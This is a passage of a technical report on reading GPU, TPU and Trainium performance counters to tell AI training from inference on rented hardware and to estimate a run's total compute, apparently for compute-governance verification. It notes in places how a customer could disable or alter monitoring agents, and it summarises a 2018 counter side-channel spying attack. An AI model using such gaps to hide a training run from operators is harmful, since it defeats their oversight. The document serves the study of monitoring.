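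Several readings are unavailable when a cloud company shares a card among virtual machines through SR-IOV, a standard that makes one physical device appear as several. AMD's *Release Notes* describe a separate version of the exporter for the host machine. The host loses the energy total, the memory used, the running totals for the XGMI links and the occupancy of each process. It keeps graphics activity, memory-engine activity, socket power and some counts of outbound XGMI traffic. A customer inside a virtual machine can't read socket power, so the host and the customer have different readings for the same job.

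An operator can also split an Instinct chip into partitions that act as separate GPUs. Activity readings then apply only to the first partition, and the others report a power draw of zero. Monitoring software that treats zero watts as idle would miss a job running on one of those other partitions.

### Google's TPUs

A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. Its main processor, which Google calls a TensorCore, contains matrix multiply units (MXUs) and units for other arithmetic, so it is closer to a whole NVIDIA SM than to one of NVIDIA's tensor cores.

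The duty cycle is the percentage of time the chip spent running a compiled program, measured over five seconds by default. It corresponds to NVIDIA's GPU utilization and has the same weakness. TensorCore utilization is more informative. Google Cloud's *Monitor Cloud TPU VMs* defines it as the number of TensorCore operations performed in a period divided by the maximum possible. The same guide defines memory-bandwidth utilization as the bandwidth used divided by the maximum, which is close to the GPM version of memory activity. Both utilization metrics require a fourth-generation TPU or later.

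The TensorCore utilization metric in Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* samples only 10 microseconds of each second, and users can't change that. Suppose the TensorCore is fully busy 40% of the time and idle otherwise, and the samples fall at random moments. The typical error would be about 22 percentage points for a five-second average, 6 points for a one-minute average and 0.8 points for a one-hour average. The metric is therefore good enough for estimating the total work of a long job, but poor for labelling a window of a few seconds.

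If a training step lasts almost exactly one second, regular sampling can also produce a false periodic pattern, as it does in the A100's power readings. Google offers a separate MXU utilization reading, but samples it only once a minute, and a value can take up to three minutes to appear.

TPUs exchange data over dedicated links within a group called a slice, and over the data-center network between slices. Neither the monitoring guide nor the library's list includes a byte count for the links inside a slice, so there is no direct counterpart to NVLink traffic. Between slices, the available metrics are mainly delays, grouped by the size and type of the exchange. In one type, the all-reduce, every chip contributes numbers and receives the combined result. Copies of a model usually combine their gradients this way during training. Frequent large all-reduces between slices would suggest training,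 because separate copies of a finished model have little reason to combine their results. However, a model too large for one slice could also produce them during inference.

The library also includes TPU-Z, a tool for diagnosing why a job has stalled. It takes a snapshot of each core and returns a fingerprint of the program running there, an identifier for the current run and, on request, details of the operation in progress. NVIDIA's continuous readings include nothing comparable. If the fingerprint stays the same through thousands of runs, the same program is repeating, which is typical of training steps but also of decode. The operation details can include number formats and matrix sizes, which might allow an analyst to identify parts of a backward pass.

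Developers who need more detail use Google's profiler, XProf. Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026) describes how the profiler converts raw counter values into percentages, such as an average utilization of 7.3% for the bus that serves the MXU. XProf can also show which units the TPU's instructions occupy in each clock cycle. According to Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026), XProf gets the timing of those instructions from markers recorded during the run, but it gets the units' utilization from static analysis of the program's instructions, not from measurement.

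### Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out two families of its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia. Their processors, called NeuronCores, have separate engines for matrix, vector and other work. AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide* describes a program that runs on the rented server and reports every five seconds by default. It gives each NeuronCore's utilization and floating-point operations per second, so an observer doesn't have to estimate the operation rate from an activity fraction. On Trainium2, the utilization figure can combine two physical cores. In AWS's sample output, one core at 21% and another at 63% appear as a single 42%.

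Neuron Monitor also divides memory by purpose, which could help distinguish training from inference. Its "constants" category holds a model's weights during inference, but only constants during training. Training changes the weights, so they presumably appear under another category, such as "tensors". If so, a workload with tens of gigabytes of constants is probably inference. AWS doesn't present this as a test, and a customer could defeat it by loading the weights in another way.

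The program also counts completed executions of the compiled model and reports how long they took. A training step for a large model often takes seconds and a decode step tens of milliseconds, so these figures can help distinguish the two, although software can divide one training step into several executions.

Neuron Monitor has no readings for memory bandwidth or traffic between chips. Those require Neuron Explorer, which replaced an older profiler that AWS no longer supports. AWS's *Profile Parquet Schema Reference* gives exact formulas for its main figures:

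- Tensor engine active time is the share of time in which the matrix engine is processing at least one instruction, excluding certain waits.
- Hardware FLOPs utilization is the number of operations the tensor engine performed, divided by the most it could have performed in the same time.
- Model FLOPs utilization is the same ratio for useful operations only. It leaves out matrix instructions that the compiler adds to rearrange data.
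- Memory-bandwidth utilization is the number of bytes read and written, divided by the elapsed time and the maximum bandwidth.

The gap between the first and third of these can be large. AWS's *Summary Viewer* describes a warning that appears when useful operations are less than half of what the engine's active time would allow. Small matrices are a common cause. Unlike NVIDIA's tensor activity metric, the profiler can also convert operations in different number formats to a common scale, counting an 8-bit operation on Trainium2 as half a 16-bit one.

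The units are also easy to misread. Neuron Monitor reports utilization as a percentage, but most profiler fields whose names end in "percent" are fractions, so a value of 0.378 means 37.8%.

### Profilers from Huawei and Tenstorrent

Huawei's profiler for its Ascend chips records the memory each operation uses and when the software allocates and releases it, according to Huawei's *Timeline and Summary Data*. These records could reveal a training run. During the forward pass, the software normally keeps each layer's output until the backward pass, which visits the layers in reverse, needs it. The software would therefore tend to release the most recently allocated memory first. Inference doesn't require keeping the outputs for so long. Some training software saves memory by discarding the outputs and recomputing them later, which would weaken the pattern.

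Tenstorrent, a smaller chip maker, provides counters for each core of its processors, but its *Profiling TT-NN Operations* warns that some waits for data do not register on any of them. A low stall count therefore does not prove that a core was kept supplied with data.

### The readings side by side

The table gives the nearest counterpart to each NVIDIA reading. "Profiler" marks AMD's optional profiling readings and the figures from Neuron Explorer.

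| NVIDIA reading | AMD Instinct | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium and Inferentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Graphics-engine activity, % | Duty cycle, % of time, over 5 s | NeuronCore utilization, %, every 5 s |
| SM activity | Time processing vector instructions, % (profiler) | None listed | Active time of each engine, fraction (profiler) |
| SM occupancy | Occupancy, % of maximum (profiler) | None listed | None listed |
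| Tensor activity | MFMA utilization, % (profiler) | TensorCore utilization, % of maximum operations, 10 µs each second; MXU utilization, %, every 60 s | Tensor engine active time, fraction (profiler); operations per second, every 5 s |
| Memory activity | Memory-engine activity, %; kilobytes read and written (profiler) | Bandwidth used, % of maximum | Bandwidth used, fraction of maximum (profiler) |
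| NVLink bytes | XGMI traffic, kilobytes per link | None listed within a slice; delays in µs between slices | Size and duration of each exchange (profiler) |
| PCIe bytes | Bandwidth in use, megabits per second | Transfer delays, µs, for traffic between slices | Bytes moved between host and chip (profiler) |
| Memory used | Megabytes | Bytes, every 5 s | Bytes by purpose, every 5 s |
| Power | Watts | None listed | Optional |
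| Energy | Microjoules, running total | None listed | None listed |
| Interval where none is given | Depends on the collecting software; 10 s by default in Omnia | 1 s at the fastest in the library | The profiler records individual instructions |
| Who sees the readings | The operator; host and customer see different parts under SR-IOV | The customer and, by default, Google | The customer, who can forward them to AWS's monitoring service |

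The entry for power on Amazon's chips comes from Bindplane's *AWS Neuron*, the documentation of a third-party monitoring product.

### Recognising workloads on another chip

A threshold learned on one chip family can fail on another even when the work is identical. In NVIDIA's test on an A100, tensor activity was 93% while the chip ran at 81% of its peak operation count. A metric defined like Google's TensorCore utilization would have read 81%. A classifier with a threshold of 85% would reach opposite conclusions from these two readings of the same ten seconds of work.

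*Stop Training Blind* (Chatterjee and Nasiri) suggests that operators set an alert for when TensorCore utilization falls below 70% during training. The 608 H100 training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied averaged 25% of peak, so the same threshold would probably flag most of them.

Monitoring software can hide these differences. OpenLIT, a third-party tool, reports utilization under one name for GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. This is convenient for a dashboard, but anyone who trains a classifier on the combined data should keep each chip's maker and model as separate inputs.

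After an idle period, Trainium2's tensor engine starts at about half its maximum utilization and takes about 3 microseconds to reach full speed. This gradual start limits sudden swings in current. A job with many short gaps therefore loses more throughput than one with the same amount of idle time in a single block.

Patterns that come from the algorithm should carry over between chips better than absolute levels. Training repeats the same cycle of steps on any of these chips, but an observer can see the cycle only if the readings are frequent enough. A five-second window contains 50 values from DCGM at its fastest setting, five brief samples of TensorCore utilization and a single report from Neuron Monitor at its default setting. An operator would need to run known training and inference jobs on a new chip family, and retrain or at least recalibrate the classifier, before relying on it there.

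A company that designs its chips, writes their compiler and runs the data center can combine more evidence than one that rents out another maker's hardware. When Google runs its own models, for example, it can compare the counters with the compiled program and the job's records. It has less evidence about customers' jobs. Chatterjee and Nasiri describe a monitoring agent, pre-installed on Google's standard TPU system images, that sends readings to Google's monitoring database, but a customer can stop it with one command. The agent reads TensorCore and memory-bandwidth utilization directly from the hardware but gets the duty cycle from software running alongside the customer's job.

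AWS offers a similar central view of its chips. According to AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Container Insights now supports Neuron UltraServers on Amazon EKS* (2025), its monitoring service can combine readings from all the machines in an UltraServer, a group of linked servers. An outside inspector would gain less from this integration, because the company under inspection would also control the definitions, the software and the records.

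## Who can read the counters on a rented GPU

Both the operator of a rented GPU, who owns the machine, and the customer, whose job is running on it, might be able to read its counters. Access depends mostly on who controls the driver, the software through which an operating system uses the GPU. NVML and DCGM both work through the driver, so the administrator of the system that contains it can read everything they offer. The main way to get readings without the driver is through the server's management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard. Its publicly documented readings are mainly power, temperature and, on newer systems, traffic between GPUs.

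| Arrangement | Where the driver runs | What the operator can read alone | What needs the customer's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service or cluster | Operator's system | All NVML and DCGM readings, matched to jobs | Nothing |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Customer's virtual machine | Management-controller readings | NVML and DCGM readings |
| Bare-metal server | Customer's operating system | Management-controller readings | NVML and DCGM readings |
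| GPU split among customers on the operator's system | Operator's system | DCGM readings for the whole GPU and each partition, but power only for the whole board | Nothing |
| Confidential virtual machine | Customer's virtual machine | Basic health readings | Other basic readings; the profiling counters are off for everyone |

### Why the detailed counters need an administrator

Before 2019, ordinary users of a shared machine could normally read the GPU's profiling counters. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) showed that this let one user spy on another. Their spy program, which had only normal permissions, shared an NVIDIA GPU with a program running a neural network and used the counters to infer the network's internal structure. UC Riverside (2018), the team's university, gives the number of neurons in a particular layer as an example. In separate attacks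 on graphics programs, the team identified the websites a person was visiting and measured the timing of keystrokes in a password box.

The result is also evidence that counters carry a lot of information about AI work, since the spy program in effect classified workloads. But the program used NVIDIA's profiling tools, which give much finer detail than DCGM's averages, so the study doesn't show that routine monitoring would reveal as much.

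The team found three sources of leakage: the amount of free GPU memory, the performance counters, and the time the spy's own operations took. It considered giving each user a separate GPU or redesigning the chips, but judged both impractical. It recommended limiting how often programs can take readings, or how precise the readings are. NVIDIA restricted access instead. Since driver version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, reading the counters has required administrator rights unless an administrator opens them to others, a rule NVIDIA traces to the study. The rule does not cover the other two sources. The vulnerability record, Tenable's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), rates the problem as medium severity, at 5.5 out of 10, and lists local access to the machine as a requirement for an attack.

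Since driver release R610, administrators have been able to grant one user or group separate permissions for activity within a single program's session on the GPU, activity across the whole GPU, and hardware tracing. An operator could therefore let an outside auditor's account read whole-GPU counters without giving it full control of the machine. The permission covers every GPU the account can already use and can't be limited to particular ones.

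Restricting the counters to administrators protects users of the same machine from each other. It doesn't determine whether the cloud company or its customer can read the counters, because either could be the administrator.

### Managed services and clusters

In a managed service, the operator installs the driver and customers submit jobs. The jobs often run in containers, which are packages of software that share the operator's system and driver. As administrator, the operator can read every counter. A customer whose job runs in a container can't read the detailed counters unless the operator allows access to them on the host or starts the container with extra permissions.

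How much the operator records depends on its settings. Omnia, the cluster toolkit, uses its 10-second default for NVIDIA chips too, and its list for them starts with the coarse utilization figures. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, profiling readings are off by default in Run:ai, the company's platform for sharing GPUs within an organisation. To get them, an administrator has to reconfigure DCGM Exporter, turn on the software that aggregates its output, and then enable the readings in the platform's settings. The platform then shows SM activity, occupancy, tensor activity, memory activity and link traffic for each GPU, machine, pod (a group of containers that run together) and workload.

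Having the readings grouped by workload may be as useful to an operator as the extra counters. If a customer trains a model on 64 GPUs, an operator with this grouping sees one job with 64 sets of readings that rise and fall together. An operator who only rents out machines has to infer that the 64 busy GPUs belong to the same job.

### Virtual machines and monitoring agents

Cloud companies can also assign a whole physical GPU to a customer's virtual machine, which is called passthrough. Only the driver inside the virtual machine can then access the GPU (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The operator still runs the host, but running nvidia-smi there would show nothing about that GPU.

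The customer now has administrator rights on the rented machine. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a support guide from the cloud company Crusoe last updated in March 2026, explains how an administrator can give other users of the same machine access to the counters. The steps change the driver's configuration inside the customer's system, so the cloud company doesn't need to act.

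The operator can get driver readings from such a machine only through an agent, a program that runs in the customer's system and sends readings out. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent for its Fleet Intelligence service collects. Some items describe the machine, such as its network addresses, driver version and GPU serial numbers. Others are recurring readings from DCGM, including clock speeds, GPU memory used, memory errors, and how long heat or power limits slowed the chip.

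Those recurring readings can show that a GPU is loaded, but they are weak evidence of what it is doing. A model server and a training job can both fill the memory and keep the clock high for days. The machine descriptions include private network addresses, which NVIDIA collects partly to group machines on the same internal network. That grouping could help an operator work out which rented machines belong to one large job.

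Tensor activity is harder to collect this way. According to NVIDIA, DCGM's background service needs superuser rights to read the profiling counters. Only the customer can grant those rights inside the virtual machine.

Google and Amazon have different defaults for monitoring their own AI chips. Google's TPU agent sends readings to Google, while Amazon's Neuron Monitor sends them every five seconds to the customer, who decides whether to forward them. Google's default should produce a far more complete archive, since most customers have no reason to change it. But a customer with something to hide can stop the agent or try to alter what it sends. An operator could make running the agent a condition of the rental, which would at least give the operator a reason to ask why a machine stopped reporting.

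### Bare-metal servers and the management controller

A bare-metal customer rents the entire server, and no operator software runs underneath the operating system. As in a virtual machine with passthrough, the customer has access to the driver's readings, and the operator needs an agent to get them.

The operator can still use the baseboard management controller. It has its own memory and network connection, and technicians use it to restart, update and repair servers remotely, including those that host virtual machines. An operator who rents out bare metal has good reason to keep customers from controlling it, because they could use it to interfere with the server's firmware.

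NVIDIA's *Redfish API* shows what one of the company's power-management programs reads through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. On the DGX H100, the program reads each GPU's average power and power limit, and the whole server's power. On the newer DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, it reads each GPU's current power, temperature and running energy total. Redfish is on by default on the B200, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*.

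The energy total is particularly useful to an operator who takes readings infrequently. If it rises by 36,600 joules in a minute, the GPU drew an average of 610 watts. That average includes every burst, but the operator can't see any rhythm of training steps within the minute.

Newer servers provide more readings. NVIDIA's manual for the DGX GB200 lists the bytes sent and received on each of the machine's 72 NVLink connections, 18 for each of its four GPUs. It lists traffic with and without protocol data separately, which would avoid the uncertainty about headers in DCGM's NVLink reading. It also lists a sensor for the power of each GPU's memory, which might serve as a rough substitute for memory activity. NVIDIA warns that the readings can change with the hardware and firmware, so an operator has to check which ones a particular server provides. Where these readings are available, the operator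 can see how hard each GPU works and how much data it exchanges with other GPUs, without any software in the customer's system.

This route also works on servers other than NVIDIA's own. OpenBMC, an open-source management-controller software project, supports energy, power, temperature and voltage sensors on NVIDIA GPUs.

The controller may also provide detailed counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur list performance counters among the GPU data it can normally access, but don't say which ones. The full lists are harder to find. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* cites the company's telemetry catalogue and its management specification for eight-GPU Hopper servers only by their document numbers in NVOnline, NVIDIA's portal for partners. An inspector who wants to rely on the controller for these counters would need to get those documents or test the server in question.

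The same interface lets the operator change a GPU's power limit. In NVIDIA's example for the B200, the allowed range is 200 to 1,000 watts. An operator could therefore slow down a job that it cannot inspect.

### GPUs split among several customers

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own SMs and share of memory. An operator that runs the host system can use DCGM to get readings for the whole GPU and for each partition. On Hopper and later chips, GPM can also sample a single partition.

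The whole-GPU figure mixes the customers together. In an example from NVIDIA, an A100 with 98 SMs available to partitions has two partitions of 42 SMs each, and both run matrix multiplications at full load. Tensor activity is about 0.953 in each partition. For the whole GPU it is 0.817, because 14 of the SMs belong to no partition:

0.953 × (42 + 42) ÷ 98 ≈ 0.817

The whole-GPU reading would fall to about 0.41 if one customer stopped or if both halved their load. Only the partition readings distinguish one customer training a model from two customers with lighter work.

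Partitioning makes the basic readings less useful. The power reading covers the whole board, so the operator can't tell how much power each customer's job uses. The GPU utilization reading can be missing. In an nvidia-smi printout from a partitioned A100, that column contains only "N/A". An operator who rents out partitions therefore depends more on the profiling counters than one who rents out whole GPUs.

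Those counters can also be wrong. *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a February 2024 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes running the same test load on two partitions of an A100, one with 42 SMs and the other with 56. SM activity was 0.977 on one partition and 1.294 on the other, although it is a fraction that can't exceed 1. SM occupancy was 0.122 and 0.162.

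In both cases the second value is about 1.33 times the first, which is also the ratio of 56 to 42. The most likely explanation is that the software divided both partitions' activity by the SM count of the smaller one. If so, the larger partition's true SM activity was about 0.97, as expected under full load. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this in the post.

A value of 1.294 is obviously wrong, but if the same error affected a half-idle partition, a true SM activity of 0.49 would appear as 0.65, and a range check would not catch it. Before using partition readings to classify jobs, an operator should run a known load on partitions of different sizes and compare the results.

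### Confidential computing

In the arrangements described so far, the operator could in principle break into the customer's system and read its data. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the driver inside the virtual machine agrees on a secret key with the GPU's firmware, so data crosses PCIe only in encrypted form. Before the job starts, the customer can check signed evidence of the GPU's identity, firmware and mode, a step called attestation.

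On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the full confidential mode turns off the performance counters for both the customer and the operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the same reason as in 2018: someone could use the counters to infer what the GPU is doing. A separate development mode keeps the encryption and leaves the counters on, but GPUs started in this mode fail attestation (NVIDIA, 2025). Even a willing customer therefore can't give an inspector both a valid attestation and a record of the profiling counters from the same session.

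DCGM's profiling readings use the same counters as the developer tools, so they should also be unavailable in confidential mode. GPM may still work, because Wassermann and colleagues saw no conflict between it and the profilers, which suggests that it may use separate hardware. NVIDIA's description of the mode doesn't mention GPM, so an operator or customer would have to test it.

The management controller loses access to anything that could expose the customer's data and keeps only what Nertney and Mandakolathur call an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". They don't list the readings this includes, but temperature is very likely among them, and power is plausible, since the operator has to cool and supply the server. The driver still runs inside the virtual machine, so the customer can probably still read basic figures such as memory used, though NVIDIA's white paper doesn't specify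 these either. The operator can measure the server's electricity use whatever mode the GPU is in.

In NVIDIA's August 2025 release, confidential mode was poorly suited to large training runs. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine could have either one GPU or all eight in a server, and with eight, the NVLink traffic was unencrypted. On Blackwell, the release supported only one GPU per virtual machine. The release also excluded GPUDirect RDMA, which large training clusters use to exchange data between servers by letting network cards read and write GPU memory directly.

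Inference has fewer of these problems. NVIDIA later measured how much confidential mode slows a server with B300 GPUs, a newer Blackwell model, and found minimal slowdown once the server was handling a steady load. The test model's 397 billion one-byte weights don't fit in the 288 gigabytes of memory on one B300, so the test must have used several GPUs together. If companies widely adopt confidential mode for ordinary inference, missing counters will be weak evidence that a customer is hiding a training run.

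## A language model in training, seen through the counters

A large training run is one of the easier workloads to recognise from GPU counters, because the same short pattern repeats many thousands of times. The pattern comes from the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step that make up each training step, and from the data GPUs exchange during it. How clearly the pattern shows depends on the model, how engineers divide the work among GPUs, and how often the monitoring software reads the counters.

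### One step on eight GPUs

In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) studied the training of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on one server with eight AMD MI300X GPUs. They used PyTorch, a standard AI software library, and 16-bit numbers. They ran 20 iterations, with one optimizer step at iteration 15, and analysed the last ten. Recording the counters forced the kernels to run one after another, so the researchers took timings from a separate trace and matched them to the counter data.

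The software split the work using fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each GPU trains on different examples but permanently stores only an eighth of the weights. Before it works on a layer, it collects the other seven eighths of that layer's weights from the other GPUs. It deletes them afterwards and collects them again for the backward pass. The GPUs then add up their gradients, and each keeps the eighth it needs to update its share of the weights.

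This makes the link traffic easy to predict. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, so each GPU receives 14 gigabytes in the forward pass and another 14 in the backward pass. If the gradients are also 16-bit, they add 14 more. The total of 42 gigabytes per step doesn't depend on how many examples the GPU processes. Most of the traffic flows while the GPU is computing, so the link counters show activity through much of the step instead of a single burst at the end.

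The backward pass took the most time, followed by the forward pass. Matrix multiplications took about 60% of their combined time. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, took much of the rest, and its time grows with the square of the length of the text. Normalization and other memory-bound operations also take time, so tensor activity stays well below 1 even in the busiest part of a step.

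The optimizer step took very little time. The test included only one optimizer step, but arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. With 8,192 tokens per GPU and six operations per weight per token, the forward and backward passes need about 390 trillion operations, which take at least 0.3 seconds at the MI300X's peak rate. Each GPU then updates 1 billion weights. If all the values are 32-bit, the update moves 28 bytes per weight, or 28 gigabytes, which takes about 5 milliseconds at full memory bandwidth. The update therefore takes less than 2% of the training step, and readings taken every 100 milliseconds would average it with the work around it.

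The boundary between steps is easier to see than the optimizer. At the end of a step the GPUs must finish exchanging gradients, and at the start of the next they must collect the first layers' weights before they can compute. Kurzynski and colleagues found the largest gaps between kernels at these two points and in the optimizer step, which consists of many small kernels.

The table shows the pattern that these findings and the definitions of the readings imply for training that splits up the weights this way.

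| Part of the run | SM activity | Tensor activity | Memory activity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | High | High, with brief dips | Moderate | Weights, over the GPU links |
| Backward pass | High | High, for about twice as long | Moderate | Weights and gradients, over the GPU links |
| Waiting for an exchange to finish | Moderate, because exchange kernels run on the SMs | Near zero | Low | High over the GPU links, or uneven if one GPU is late |
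| Optimizer step | High, with gaps | Near zero | High | Little |
| Checkpoint | Low | Near zero | Low | Weights and optimizer data, over PCIe |

### Why thousands of GPUs move together

A GPU can't start the next training step until it has the updated weights, which depend on gradients from every other GPU, so all of them wait for the slowest one. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin et al., 2025) describes a diagnostic tool that Alibaba Cloud runs on clusters with about 100,000 GPUs in total. The paper's three largest detailed cases are image and video generators, which synchronise in the same way as language models. All three ran on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

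| Job | GPUs | Expected step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video | 3,072 | 3.5 s | 5 s |
| Video generation | 3,400 | 8.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Text to picture | 2,560 | 5 s | 9 s |

In the 3,400-GPU job, the programs driving three GPUs spent 23 to 33% of their time preparing memory for input data, while the other 3,397 GPUs waited. Some servers also had slow network connections. Removing 20 of these servers cut the time per training step to 9.5 seconds, and running fewer data-loading processes cut it to 9.2. Finally, distributing the videos more evenly cut it to 8.5 seconds, because the busiest GPU had been computing for 46% longer than the least busy one.

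Delays like these lower tensor activity even on healthy GPUs. GPU utilization may not fall, because a GPU waiting for data is often still running an exchange kernel. A badly tuned training run therefore shows high GPU utilization and low tensor activity on thousands of chips at once. Some other workloads show the same pattern, so an operator would want to check whether the readings on all the chips change together.

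Guan and colleagues also showed how much detail a one-second average removes. They halved the speed of one network connection in a group of 32 GPUs that pass data around in rings. Average throughput fell for every GPU in the affected ring. In readings taken thousands of times a second, the slow connection ran at a low but steady rate, while the others jumped between full speed and zero as they waited for it. In one-second readings they would all look much the same, so an operator could tell that the job had slowed down but not which connection was at fault.

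The steps repeat because the software runs the same kernels on matrices of the same or nearly the same size each time. Engineers usually pad or cut texts to a few fixed lengths to keep the sizes consistent. The EROICA tool depends on this regularity. It identifies the pattern of a step from ten identical sequences of data-loading and optimizer calls, and it starts an investigation when the average of the last 50 steps is more than 5% longer than the shortest recent one. This threshold would cause frequent false alarms if healthy steps varied much in duration.

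How work is divided among the GPUs affects which links are busy. Go, Wu and colleagues trained several language models, including GPT-3 175B and Llama 3 70B, for *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025), using clusters of 64 H100s and 32 H200s (the H100's successor, with more memory). When they split each multiplication across several GPUs, traffic over NVLink and PCIe rose steeply, to more than 70 gigabytes per GPU in some configurations, and power draw was lower. When they instead gave each group of GPUs its own set of layers, PCIe traffic was lower and mostly passed through the GPUs at the boundaries between groups, but peak power was higher.

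Physical differences between chips also show up. Go and colleagues found that GPUs near the warm-air exhaust ran hotter and lowered their clocks more often. At one point, a power failure in a single server made its GPUs more than four times slower and delayed the whole run.

### Power swings, evaluation and checkpoints

Because the GPUs compute and wait together, their power draw rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power readings taken every 0.1 seconds on servers with four H100s each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, on 2 to 16 servers, and trained the image generator Stable Diffusion v2 on 1 to 16 servers.

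The language model runs began with about three minutes of loading and setup. After that, power swung as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data, and the swings grew with the number of servers. If the recording software used the H100's default one-second average, the real swings within each step were sharper than those in the published curves.

The image generator's power swings were larger. Power across 16 servers moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, or 0.75 to 3 kilowatts per server. An idle server draws 0.42 kilowatts, and the processors in a fully loaded one are rated at 3.52. The range was widest during evaluation, when the program stops training and generates images to test the model's quality. Evaluation uses only forward passes, so the training job is doing inference during those minutes, and it would be reasonable for a classifier given only that part of the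 run to label it inference.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, from which a run can resume after a failure. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) shows GPU current falling abruptly from its peak to near idle during checkpointing in the training of GPT-2, a small language model. The paper also reports that the hardware often still draws 60 to 70% of peak power during ordinary pauses in the training loop, because the GPU keeps its clock high for the next batch. Tensor activity falls to near zero in these pauses, so it distinguishes computation from pauses more clearly than power does.

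How long a checkpoint takes depends mainly on storage. For the 8-billion-weight model above, the weights and two running averages take up 96 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, or 12 gigabytes per GPU. Copying each GPU's share to the host over PCIe takes about 0.2 seconds. If the software then writes to disk in the background, the checkpoint is hard to tell from any other pause, but if the GPUs have to wait for the disk, it could take minutes.

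Over an hour or more, these fluctuations average out. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large, fairly constant industrial load that runs for days to months, with thousands of chips at or near their rated power. The highest average measured for any training job in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) was somewhat lower, at 7.79 kilowatts per server, or 76% of the rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts.

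### The same run at 1, 10 and 60 seconds

Suppose a step lasts 8.5 seconds, with tensor activity at 0.70 for the first 7.5 seconds and at zero for the last second while the GPUs finish an exchange. Real waits are more scattered, but a total of one second is realistic. On most GPUs in the 3,400-GPU job, one type of exchange alone held up the work 9 to 16% of the time.

| Interval | Tensor activity readings | What remains visible |
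|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 75 readings of 0.70, then ten of 0 | The shape of each step |
| 1 s | Mostly 0.70, with one reading of 0 or two of 0.35 in each step | The length of a step |
| 10 s | Between 0.56 and 0.63 | The average level, and a false cycle of about 57 seconds |
| 60 s | Between 0.61 and 0.62 | The average level |

Reading the counters every 10 seconds produces a false cycle of about 57 seconds, because each reading starts 1.5 seconds later in the step than the one before. A classifier could still use this cycle as a sign that something is repeating, but the period would be wrong. For smaller jobs, the pattern disappears at shorter sampling intervals. The eight-GPU job above could have a step of well under a second, so even one-second readings would average over more than a whole step.

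With one reading every 60 seconds, an operator can still see slower events. A 30-second checkpoint would halve one reading, from about 0.61 to 0.31, on every GPU in the job at the same time. The GPUs also start, stop after a failure, and resume together. Memory use normally stays high and nearly flat throughout because the software keeps the memory it has reserved. A large scientific simulation can show the same coordination, though usually with less tensor activity and more 64-bit arithmetic.

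Slow counter readings are much better for totals than for timing. Pedersen and colleagues followed a language model's training on 6,144 GB200s for 711 hours and compared utilization calculated from the counters with the training software's figure. The two had a correlation of 0.72 moment by moment, and 0.98 when both were averaged over each of the run's 174 jobs.

### Estimating a run's total compute

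An operator can therefore estimate how much arithmetic a whole run involved. Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, with an average tensor activity of 0.40. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the total is

10,000 × 0.40 × 989 × 10¹² × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The average has to include checkpoints, failures and restarts. If the 0.40 covers only running time, and the job was down for a tenth of the 90 days, the estimate is 11% too high.

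The estimate also assumes that the chips run at their full tensor clock of 1,830 megahertz and use only 16-bit numbers. The next table changes those assumptions. The table's lower clock, 1,352 megahertz, is the average that Pedersen and colleagues measured on an H100 during continuous multiplication.

| Assumptions | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Full clock, all 16-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Lower clock, all 16-bit | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
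| Lower clock, half of the operations 8-bit | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Lower clock, all 8-bit | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Lower clock, all 16-bit, leaving out recomputed work | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

The clock is the easiest of these to correct because DCGM reports it, but it would be hard to guess without that reading. A training job that often waits puts less strain on the chip than continuous multiplication does, so its clock is probably higher than 1,352 megahertz. Software also affects the clock. When Kurzynski and colleagues switched to a newer version of FSDP, with the same model on the same GPUs, the clock rose by 20 to 25% at almost the same power. They suspect that steadier memory use left more of the power budget for a faster clock.

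The number format causes a larger error, because 8-bit arithmetic runs at twice the rate of 16-bit and tensor activity doesn't distinguish the two. For a mixture of formats, the right peak is the harmonic mean of their peaks, weighted by operations. If half of the operations are 8-bit, they take half as long as the others, and the effective peak is about 1,319 trillion operations per second. An analyst who doesn't know the mixture can only give a range whose top is twice its bottom.

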